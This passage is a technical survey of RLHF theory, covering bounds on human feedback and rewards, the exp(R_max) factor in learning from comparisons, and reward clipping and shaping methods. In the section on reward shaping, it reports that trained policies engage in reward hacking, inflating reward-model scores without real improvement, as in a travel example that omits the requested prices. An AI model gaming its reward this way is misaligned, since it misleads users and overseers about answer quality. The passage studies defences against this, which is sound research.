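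| Discount factor γ | L/μ | Third error term | Most that ignoring feedback can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single step) | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

The third error term is the larger of the two whenever L/μ exceeds 2/(1 − γ). The comparison covers only this term because a company that ignored the ratings would still have errors from limited rounds and clients.

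For single-step tasks, such as answering one prompt, the condition on λH_max limits the loss from ignoring the feedback to 2με/(3L). The first and fifth assumptions together imply that μ is never larger than L, so this loss is at most two thirds of ε. Whenever the condition holds for such a task, the company could therefore discard every rating and lose less than the error the theorem allows. In longer tasks the feedback can matter more. With γ = 0.99 and L/μ = 10, the theorem permits a λH_max of ε/30, and ignoring feedback that strong could cause a loss of up to 6.7ε.

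The repaired version has no such condition. It allows feedback of any weight, provided there are enough clients and samples to average out the noise.

Fan and colleagues also describe a trade-off between personalisation and overall performance. They state that as λ grows, the distance between the clients' policies and the shared policy increases at a rate of λ², environment reward falls at a rate of λ, and the number of samples needed rises at a rate of λ. Their proof of the first two claims shows only that the changes are no faster than this, not that they happen. The third claim relies on a term proportional to λ, but the sample count in the second theorem does not contain λ.

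### Two experiments with simulated ratings

The main experiment uses a version of the MovieLens film ratings dataset with 100,836 ratings by 610 users. Fan and colleagues chose ten of these users at random as clients and trained a model to predict whether each would give a film at least four stars. Training lasted five rounds, with five local passes through the data in each.

The experiment used a program to simulate human feedback. The program took the user's stored rating, added Gaussian noise, and compared the result with the model's prediction. It returned −1 if the prediction was more than half a point too high, 1 if more than half a point too low, and 0 otherwise. It also compared pairs of films and returned −1 or 1 when the model had ranked them wrongly. Each client used these responses to train its own reward model.

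Average accuracy over five runs rose from 62.86% to 77.71%. By the last round, accuracy for individual clients ranged from 55.54% to 75.28%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper describes overall accuracy as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies. If the weights were the same in every run, overall accuracy could not exceed 75.28%. How well the model ranked films also varied widely, with a rank correlation of 0.06 for one client and 0.61 for another. A run with 50 clients showed similar trends.

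This feedback always satisfies the sixth assumption because the program adds noise to the stored rating before converting it to one of three values, so even very large noise can't take the feedback out of range. The program doesn't simulate fatigue, changing standards or exaggeration meant to sway the result. The experiment also doesn't compare this limit with a wider range or with unlimited feedback, so it can't show whether the limit helped.

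The feedback also differs in meaning from the theorem's H. It indicates which way to correct a prediction. An accurate prediction gets 0 and one that is too low gets 1, so a policy that maximized this direct feedback would predict ratings that were too low. The clients also used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, whereas the convergence proof covers only policy gradients. Fan and colleagues regard the steady rise in accuracy as consistent with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but five rounds of rising accuracy would also be consistent with many other rates.

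In the second experiment, five clients trained the small language model GPT-2 to write film reviews, using about 10,000 existing reviews each. A sentiment classifier served as the rater. Each client gave the classifier's score a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 and the remaining weight to a measure of fluency. In a single run, the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. The client that gave sentiment a weight of 0.9 had the largest gain in sentiment score but lost some fluency.

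This gain does not follow from the published guarantee. If the sentiment score can reach 1, then even in the best case of L/μ = 1, the third error term for a client with a weight of 0.9 is at least 0.9, which is several times the gain.

### Proofs that depend on what ratings mean

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH with a different kind of condition. The algorithm multiplies the score function by the person's feedback f, in the update that the first section gave. Their convergence argument requires that, for every state and action,

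E[f] = Q(s,a) − v(s)

Q(s,a) is the discounted total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. The other term, v(s), can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. So a trainer may be generous in difficult situations and strict in easy ones, as long as the differences between actions are right on average. The argument includes no explicit limit on the size of f.

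A small example shows why v(s) is harmless. Suppose a one-parameter policy chooses answer A (Q = 2) and answer B (Q = 1) equally often. The score function is ½ for A and −½ for B. If the trainer's feedback equals Q and the step size is 1, the average update is ¼ × (2 − 1) = 0.25, which makes A more likely. The table shows what happens when the trainer adds 10 points to both answers, or only to B, perhaps because B sounds more confident.

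| Feedback for A and B | Average update | Standard deviation of the update | Average update after clipping at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 12 and 11 | 0.25 | 5.75 | 0 |
| 2 and 11 | −2.25 | 3.25 | −0.75 |

Adding 10 to both ratings doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates much noisier. Clipping at 5 then turns both ratings into 5, so the policy stops learning which answer is better. Adding 10 only to B's rating makes training favour B, the worse answer. Clipping reduces the harm by two thirds, but training still favours B.

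Feedback that is right on average isn't quite enough to guarantee convergence, since noise with infinite variance could still prevent it. Finite variance would normally be enough, as the previous section explained, but MacGlashan and colleagues don't state such conditions. They say that convergence follows trivially from earlier work on policy gradients.

The buttons in COACH do not firmly limit feedback either, because the real-time version adds together presses made in quick succession. Three quick presses of a +4 button count as 12.

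The condition on the average is also demanding because Q depends on the learner's current policy, so the trainer has to judge an action by where it leads given how this learner will behave afterwards. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that perfect feedback would require the trainer to look inside the learner, and that in practice trainers estimate its policy by watching it. One natural choice for v(s) is the learner's average result from that state. The feedback is then the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. This advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts the action, so the trainer should gradually stop praising a good habit. FedRLHF's H(s,a), by contrast, is a fixed rating for each action in each state, whatever the learner has learned so far. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's ratings depend on the learner's earlier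 behaviour.

COACH can go wrong when a trainer means something else by the numbers, even if they are small. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined three things a trainer might report:

- the immediate reward for the action
- 1 if the action is what the trainer would have done, and 0 if not
- the action's advantage

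They conclude that the original COACH should converge properly with the third but may settle on a poor policy with the other two. The version they examine keeps a running record of past score functions, which lets a rating apply to earlier actions. It has no discount factor, so it weights distant rewards the same as immediate ones.

In their example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left for a total of 14. This problem arises even though no rating exceeds 10, and it also arises when feedback is limited to 0 or 1.

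Shah and colleagues fix this with a variant called E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. They prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. With immediate rewards, it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a point where the gradient is zero but the policy is not the best one nearby). For feedback of 0 or 1, they show that the trainer's intended policy is also the one that collects the most 1s. If the learner gets close to that policy, its loss on the real task is at most δ times the task's largest possible value, where δ measures how far the learner's choices are from the intended ones.

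All three proofs assume that the trainer's feedback is consistent and matches the formula exactly. In the accompanying test, E-COACH ran for 150 episodes on a ten-by-ten grid and did well with each kind of feedback, with results averaged over ten runs. Shah and colleagues mention evidence that people do not usually report immediate rewards, so one of the three cases may be rare in practice.

### A proof that does use the limit

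TIC-GRPO, the variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization from the previous section, comes with a proof in which the reward limit R is needed from the start. Pang and colleagues do not assume a maximum length for the gradient or a maximum variance for its estimate. They derive both from R and from L, which here is the limit on how fast the score function changes. If no answer is longer than D tokens, then

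‖∇J‖² ≤ R² · L · D

and the gradient changes at a rate of at most 2R · L · D. These two results replace the first two assumptions in FedRLHF, and a larger reward limit loosens both.

The proof also needs the limit on rewards to control the noise from a group of answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the group's average reward makes each answer's update depend on the other answers' rewards. Pang and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the update as an average over pairs of answers, where each pair contributes half the difference in rewards times the difference in (reweighted) score functions. Rewards between −R and R differ by at most 2R, so they can replace the reward difference with 2R and analyse only the score functions. Finite reward variance would not be enough for this step, because the most extreme rewards might go to the answers with the largest score functions, and the product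 could then have infinite variance.

They also show that the dependence on R² is real. For every R and L, they construct a policy with a vocabulary of two tokens for which the variance from one answer is at least a fixed multiple of

R² · L · (1 − 1/|G|) / D

where |G| is the number of answers in a group. A cleverer proof might improve the constants, but no proof could guarantee, for all problems of this kind, a variance that grows more slowly than R². Without any limit on rewards, there would be no guarantee of this form.

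With the best step size, the average squared gradient over N − 1 refreshes of the sampling policy is at most

6144 · R²LD / (N − 1) + 102 · (1 − 1/|G|) · R²LD · √( (c/(N − 1)) · (1/B + 32 · ln|V|/|G|) )

Here B is the number of prompts in a batch, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and c is a cap on the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. Both terms shrink as training continues, so the reward limit does not leave a permanent error of the kind that the third term adds in FedRLHF.

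The constants are too large for the theorem to be very informative about real training runs. Every policy, trained or not, has a squared gradient of at most R²LD. With 32 prompts, groups of 16 answers, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a cap of 1.2, the theorem gives a smaller upper bound than this only after about 274,000 refreshes. Choosing a smaller R wouldn't reduce that number, because R² is a factor in both terms of the theorem's bound and in R²LD.

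The proof treats the reward as a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, and the experiments use mathematics problems, so neither involves a person whose judgement varies from day to day. A reward model meets the proof's assumptions about the reward if its scores are bounded.

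## Why comparisons still need a bound on the underlying reward

Software records a choice between two answers as 0 or 1, so nobody can enter an extreme value such as 1,000, and the choice's variance is at most ¼. Most proofs about learning from comparisons still assume a limit on the rewards behind the choices, because training has to infer those rewards from how often one answer beats another. When the better answer almost always wins, its win rate gives very little information about how much better it is.

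### Inferring a reward gap from a win rate

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is higher by g wins with probability p = σ(g). Solving for the gap gives

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the measured win rate is off by a small amount, the inferred gap is off by about that amount divided by the slope of the logistic curve, which is

σ′(g) = p(1 − p) = 1 / (2 + e^g + e^(−g))

The slope is 0.25 for equally good answers and approaches zero as the gap grows. The last two columns of the table show the gap someone would infer from a win rate one percentage point too low or too high.

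| True gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Slope | Inferred gap, rate one point too low | Inferred gap, rate one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.0452 | 2.80 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.00665 | 4.08 | none (above 100%) |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0000454 | 4.59 | none (above 100%) |

Dividing the error in the measured rate by the curve's slope gives errors in the estimated reward gap of about 0.05, 0.22 and 1.5 for gaps of 1, 3 and 5. The last figure is rough because the curve bends sharply there. A measured rate of 100% corresponds to an infinite gap.

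More comparisons help, but the number required grows quickly with the gap. With n independent comparisons, the win rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the inferred gap has a variance of roughly 1/(n · σ′(g)). A typical error of 0.1 therefore requires about 509 comparisons for a gap of 1, 2,214 for a gap of 3, 15,000 for a gap of 5 and 2.2 million for a gap of 10. For the two largest gaps, the worse answer wins only about 100 of those comparisons.

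### The factor exp(R_max)

A proof has to cover every reward function that its assumptions allow, so it has to use the smallest possible slope, which occurs at the largest possible gap, R_max. Dividing by that slope means multiplying by 2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max), which is where the factor exp(R_max) comes from. With no limit on the gap, the slope could be arbitrarily close to zero, and no number of comparisons would be guaranteed to recover the rewards. The bound therefore keeps the win rates informative, whereas a limit on ratings controls outliers.

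The factor appears in two 2023 analyses of comparisons collected in advance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a bound on the fitted reward's error proportional to 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest reward their assumptions allow. Zhan and colleagues defined a constant κ as the largest value of one divided by the slope, and the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with κ². If the largest gap is 5, κ² is about 22,600. The square overstates the number needed in the simple case above, where the noise in the win rate shrinks along with the slope.

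In online RLHF, the system collects new comparisons as it trains, so it can choose which answers to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, report that every earlier guarantee for this setting under the Bradley–Terry model also grew exponentially with the reward range, including the one for XPO, an algorithm Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024. Xie and colleagues asked whether any online algorithm could remain efficient when the range is large, and according to Chen and colleagues, they suspected the exponential factor might be unavoidable.

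### Why the choice of opponent matters

How easily a system can learn which answer is better depends on which answers it compares. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, whose rewards are 0, 8 and 10 if the largest allowed reward is 10. In 10,000 comparisons with the worst answer, the middle one loses about 3.4 times on average and the best one about 0.45 times, so it is hard to tell which of them is better. In a direct comparison, the best answer beats the middle one 88% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to tell, without knowing exactly how much better either is than the worst.

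An algorithm can miss this if it always compares the current policy's answer with one from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. Li and Yan prove this with an example in which the reference policy gives each of the two good answers with probability 1/k and otherwise gives the worst one. If k is at least e^10/2 (about 11,000), then with probability at least 1/64 the learner stays at least 0.01 below the best attainable score for up to e^10/2 rounds. The probability and the shortfall are both small, so the theorem shows that failure is possible, not that it is typical. It also shows that, at least for algorithms of this kind, the exponential factor is not just a weakness in the proofs.

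Taking both answers from the current policy is not always safe either. Many online algorithms add a bonus that favours answers whose rewards are uncertain. In another of Li and Yan's examples, one answer has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. How the two bad answers compare with the good one is uncertain, so the bonus leads the algorithm to keep choosing the bad ones. Comparing them with each other gives no information about the good one. With probability at least 16%, the algorithm stays at least half a point short of the best score for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the algorithm allows for and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is again about 11,000 rounds, even though the true gap is only 1.

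### How SE-POPO avoids the exponential

Chen and colleagues answer the question from Xie and colleagues with an algorithm called SE-POPO, which keeps replacing the opponent with a better one. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as the reward, where π_ref is the reference policy. SE-POPO works as follows:

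1. The reference policy serves as the first opponent.
2. In each of T rounds, the current policy and the opponent each answer a prompt, and a rater picks the better answer. Training then refits the policy to the choices so far, with a bonus for policies that would often beat the opponent according to the fitted rewards.
3. A random mixture of the policies from these rounds becomes the next opponent, and step 2 begins again. The whole process has R_max stages, rounded up.

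The bonus in step 2 is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Earlier algorithms based their bonuses on the reward itself.

A weak opponent is still useful at first. The best answer beats it almost every time. A policy with nearly the same win rate must also win well over half the time, so its answers must be better than the opponent's by at least some fixed amount. Each stage gains about this much, and after roughly R_max stages the opponent is good enough for the final step of the proof.

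That step covers cases where the learner's answer is at most one point better than the opponent's. Chen and colleagues show that the learner's shortfall in reward is then at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in win rate. If R_max is 10, this multiplier is 200, whereas the slope at a gap of 10 gives about 22,000.

The number of comparisons that SE-POPO needs to get within ε of the best reward is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

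d · R_max⁷ / ε²

where d is the number of features that determine people's preferences. The main theorem assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a linear function of these features, although an appendix extends the result to more general models.

At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while e^(R_max) is about 22,000. If all other constants were equal, R_max⁷ would be smaller than e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21.5. With a reward gap that large, the worse answer wins about once in two billion comparisons. Against a bound proportional to e^(2·R_max), the crossover would come at about 6.6. SE-POPO still requires a finite R_max, and someone has to supply its value because it sets the number of stages.

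Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a language model with eight billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds of data collection, the win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) later reported almost the same three figures in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with error margins of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the differences may be noise. SE-POPO led more clearly on the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, with 40.1% against 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO, although a different model judges the answers there.

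Another experiment used ordinary DPO to test the effect of the choice of opponent. When both answers came from the current policy, the win rate over the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When one answer always came from the starting model, it rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. This agrees with the argument about uninformative opponents, but none of these experiments varied the reward range, so they don't show how the number of comparisons needed grows with it.

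### What later papers still bound

The algorithm that Li and Yan propose compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Its regret is polynomial in all the quantities they consider, but they prove this only for a fixed list of answers to a single prompt, with rewards between 0 and r_max. Regret grows in proportion to T^((β + 1)/(β + 2)), where T is the number of rounds. This is the usual square root of T when β is 0, but the faster-growing T^(2/3) when β is 1.

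Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DEPO, gives a larger bonus to kinds of comparison that are rare in the data so far. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the weight vector has norm at most S. The slope is then at least e^(−S)/4, and their regret bound contains a factor of e^(O(S)), where the exponent is at most a fixed multiple of S. The factor remains even though they measure regret in win rates, as the analysis of SE-POPO does within each stage. This is because the bonus has to cover the uncertainty about the reward gap, and that uncertainty depends on the slope.

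Two other papers restrict rewards to between 0 and 1 and have an exponential factor in a different quantity. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that follows its current best estimate and adds no bonus for uncertainty. With a KL penalty of weight 1/η, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(ηR), so each answer's probability is within a factor of e^η of its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy therefore still produces every answer the best policy would, but possibly e^η times less often.

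Wu and colleagues state a factor of e^η in their online regret bound. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, track the constants in that proof and get η · e^(2η) under the Bradley–Terry model. Their own improved bound has the same factor. They also analyse a version with an uncertainty bonus, whose regret has no exponential dependence on η. In a small simulation with direct rewards, the greedy version did better when the KL penalty was strong and worse when it was weak.

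Realistic KL penalties can be very weak. According to Li and Yan, the best KL weight for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02, which corresponds to an η of 50 to 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, e^(2η) would then be at least 10⁴³, so a guarantee with this factor would be useless in practice.

Limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 also limits how strongly raters can agree. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the best possible answer would beat the worst possible one only 73.1% of the time. The assumption therefore rules out any question on which raters agree more strongly, including most questions with an obviously wrong answer. Dividing every reward by the same number to fit the range changes the win rates unless the formula changes too.

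Both papers also cover a general preference model, which has no underlying reward and works directly with the probability that one answer beats another. A probability is always between 0 and 1, so this model needs no assumption about rewards. It also allows cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The exponential factor in η remains for the greedy algorithm, because it comes from the KL penalty and not from the logistic curve.

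### When every rater agrees

Suppose ten raters compare two answers and all choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this result is σ(g)^10, where g is the reward gap between A and the other answer. That is 62% for a gap of 3, 94% for a gap of 5 and 99.95% for a gap of 10. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best, even though a gap of 3 is enough to make unanimity more likely than not.

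Many datasets contain only one choice per pair, so every pair is trivially unanimous. A large reward model may be able to score the chosen answer higher in every training comparison. Doubling all its scores then makes every recorded choice more probable, and so does each further doubling, so the best-fitting scores are infinite unless something else limits them.

One solution is to cap the scores, as the proofs do by searching only among rewards within a fixed range. But if the gap is capped at 10, the fitted gap is 10 whether there are three unanimous votes, ten or 3,000, so the fitted value reflects the choice of cap rather than the raters' votes.

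Regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large scores, makes the result depend on the amount of evidence. With a penalty of 0.05g², ten unanimous votes give a gap of about 3.4 and 100 give about 5.2. Stopping training early also keeps the scores finite, but the result then depends on the step size and the number of steps.

A third option is to trim the vote share before converting it to a gap. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do this in an algorithm that has no reward model. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates which way to change the policy from differences in performance, without computing derivatives. Each update has five steps:

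1. Make a second policy by moving the parameters θ a small distance μ in a random direction v.
2. Let each policy perform the task N times, and pair up the results.
3. Ask M raters which result in each pair is better.
4. Trim each vote share to lie between Δ and 1 − Δ, convert it to a reward gap with the inverse of the logistic function, and average the N gaps.
5. Multiply the average by v · d/μ, where d is now the number of parameters, and move θ in proportion to the result.

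If the raters prefer the second policy's results, the update moves the parameters towards that policy, and otherwise it moves them away. Without trimming, one unanimous vote would make the update infinite.

Zhang and Ying assume that the reward for a whole attempt lies between 0 and H, where H is the number of steps in the task. They set the trimming level, Δ, to the smallest win probability this allows. When H is 20, Δ is about two in a billion, so a unanimous vote by 1,000 raters counts as a reward gap of 20. If a single rater disagrees, the estimate drops to 6.9. For a true gap of 7, the chance that all 1,000 raters agree is about 40%, so the algorithm would often estimate the gap at nearly three times its true size. Trimming at half a vote (Δ = 0.0005) would give 7.6 for a unanimous panel, but the algorithm could then not distinguish between gaps larger than that.

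Their convergence guarantee is polynomial in H, d and the desired accuracy, but it treats the steepest slope of the inverse logistic function over the trimmed range as a constant. For the Bradley–Terry model this slope is 2 + e^H + e^(−H), or about 485 million when H is 20, so the constant still contains the exponential factor.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on a five-by-five grid where an agent's moves went in the wrong direction 40% of the time. The basic algorithm achieved an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO and −4.13 for DPO, which assumes that actions have predictable results. Each update used 1,000 pairs with 1,000 simulated raters per pair, or one million votes. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that needing so many judgements may limit the method's practical use.

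### How IPO avoids the conversion

All these remedies are necessary because the inverse logistic function turns a win rate of 100% into infinity. Azar and colleagues proposed a more general approach in 2024, which Zhang and Ying describe as maximising a non-decreasing function of the preference probability. Choosing the inverse logistic function gives DPO. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1.

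The difference is easiest to see for two answers, A and B. Let h be the change in the log-odds of giving A instead of B, compared with the reference policy. If a share p of raters prefer A, and the policy is flexible enough to fit this pair exactly, the two methods aim for

DPO: h = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

IPO: h = (2p − 1) / (2τ)

where τ is IPO's weight on the KL penalty. IPO reaches its target by minimising the squared difference between h and 1/(2τ) for a vote for A, or −1/(2τ) for a vote for B. The table uses a weight of 0.1 for both.

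| Share preferring A | DPO's target for h | IPO's target for h |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

When everyone prefers A, DPO's target is a policy that never gives B, however large β is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference. IPO multiplies the odds of A by at most e^5, or about 148, and a larger τ lowers this limit. IPO needs no assumption about R_max because it never estimates a reward.

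In return, IPO discards most of the information about how strongly people prefer an answer. When the share of raters who prefer A rises from 99% to 100%, its target changes by only 0.1, even if the raters in that last 1% are the only ones who noticed a dangerous error in B. If 60% of people prefer A but a company asks only one person, IPO's target for that pair is 5 or −5, the same as after a unanimous vote. It reaches the right target of 1 only by averaging many votes on this pair or similar ones.

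## Clipping and squashing rewards during training

IPO limits what training can learn from a vote. Engineers who train on numeric rewards can limit those rewards directly, just before the update. They did this when training on video games, before language models learned from human feedback.

### From Atari games to adaptive rescaling

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, a program that learned seven Atari games using the same settings for each. Scores vary greatly between games, so DQN's designers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the error signal and made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games. They warned that this change could also hurt performance, because the program could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

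*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) lists high scores for Atari games that range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Clipping reduces these differences between games, but it also removes differences within a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns at least 100, but both are worth 1 after clipping (*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016).

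That paper replaces clipping with a method called Pop-Art. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns, and its network predicts standardised returns. When μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. Without this adjustment, each change would distort what the network had already learned. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 0.5, which means 5 points. If a run of large rewards moves μ to 20 and σ to 100, the adjusted network outputs −0.15, which still means 5 points.

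*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied Pop-Art to a single agent learning 57 games. Without reward clipping, the agents that lacked Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of the games. Pop-Art's running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling.

Rescaling doesn't fix every problem of reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested A2C, a standard algorithm, on a simple game called Catch. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 on its own and 0.996 with Pop-Art, a rescaling method. With rewards divided by 1,000, both versions stayed close to random play.

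Researchers still clip rewards when training agents on Atari games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports real game scores, so the agent learns to maximize a different quantity from the one used to evaluate it.

### How a cut-off can reverse a ranking

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1, and option B gives a reward of 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. B's average reward is twice A's. The table compares clipping every reward at 1 with dividing every reward by 10.

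| Rewards | Mean of A | Mean of B | Variance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Both methods give B the same mean and reduce its variance to a hundredth of the original. But after clipping, A's average reward is five times B's, so training will settle on A, the worse option. Any cut-off below 5 reverses the ranking. Squashing can also reverse it. The hyperbolic tangent preserves the order of individual rewards, but the average becomes 0.76 for A and 0.2 for B.

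Clipping or squashing matters less when the reward for each choice is fixed. A reward model scores a given answer to a given prompt the same way every time, so squashing the scores with a curve that always rises can't change which answer is best. But a language model can't control exactly how each answer turns out. If it has to choose between a safe style that always scores 1 and an ambitious style that scores 10 a fifth of the time, clipping can again reverse which one scores higher on average.

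### Putting reward-model scores on a common scale

Reward-model scores have no natural zero, and their spread varies between reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes normalisation as common practice for dealing with such differences. Standardisation, one common form, subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation.

Normalising rewards does not necessarily bound them. Standardisation with a fixed mean and standard deviation, for example, sets no maximum. If the reward model gives a strange new answer a score 40 standard deviations above the mean, the standardised reward is 40.

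Standardising limits how large a score can be when the mean and standard deviation come from the same batch, because an extreme score also increases the standard deviation used to scale it. In a batch of n scores, no standardised score can exceed √(n − 1). For example, a mistyped rating of 1,000 among 63 ratings of 1 becomes √63, or about 7.9. GRPO standardises rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, so with five answers per group, no standardised reward can exceed 2.

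Normalizing scores within each group has the drawback that small differences can influence training about as much as large ones. Five answers with scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 come out almost the same as five with scores of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

### A comparison of shaping methods

Reward shaping here means changing a reward model's scores before using them in training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compares several shaping methods as defences against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. In one example from the paper, a user asks the trained model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it praises Caribbean beaches at length without giving any prices.

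Fu and colleagues first trained Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to imitate the preferred answers in a public dataset. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons from this dataset, and its rankings matched about 70% of the held-out comparisons. They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts, with a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005) and a discount factor of 0.999.

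Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each new answer with reference answers that the starting model gives to the same prompt. If r is the new answer's score and r_ref is a reference answer's score, the reward is

σ(r − r_ref)

averaged over ten reference answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer.

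In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and r₈₅ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. The win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 0 to 10.

| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
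|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.00% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Unshaped | r | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardisation | (r − μ) / s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipping | r, limited to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | ln σ(r − r₈₅) | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min–max | (r − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far) | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

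Three other methods changed the reward model instead of shaping its scores. WARM, which here averaged the weights of five reward models, reached 60.67%. A method that separates length from quality and one that penalises large scores when training the reward model both ended at 0.00%.

The figures describe one checkpoint per method, so PAR's four-point lead over min–max may not be reliable. The gap between these two methods and clipping is far too large to be due to chance. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rates of min–max and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed fairly steady.

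### Why clipping failed

Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of the mean did no better than leaving them unchanged. In the same paper, a fixed ceiling, which replaces any reward above 5 with 5, reduced reward hacking. A likely explanation is that the clipping window moves as the mean and standard deviation change, though the experiments do not test this directly.

Suppose rewards are clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, rewards above 1 count as 1. The policy then finds a trick that raises its scores to about 3. As the running mean follows, the window shifts to between 2 and 4, and answers that score 4 now earn more than answers that score 3. The policy can keep raising its scores this way indefinitely, so no fixed H_max covers the whole of training, even though the window is narrow at any moment. With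 a fixed ceiling of 5, the policy gains nothing by scoring above 5.

Standardisation has a similar weakness, since its zero point also rises with the policy's scores. Min–max uses running statistics too, but its range can only widen. If the scores so far have run from −5 to 15, it divides every difference by 20 but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. This shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1 would with the original scores. In a separate test with unshaped scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score and improved the win rate. Min–max may therefore have worked mainly by strengthening the KL penalty.

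PAR strengthens the KL penalty only where scores are high. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(reward/β). How strongly it favours the better of two answers therefore depends on the difference in their rewards divided by β. If two answers score 5 and 7 points above a single reference answer and β = 0.005, the best policy under unshaped rewards multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^400. PAR turns the scores into 0.9933 and 0.9991, which reduces the multiplier to about 3. For answers 0 and 2 points above the reference, PAR's multiplier is still about e^76, so training still strongly favours better answers at the start.

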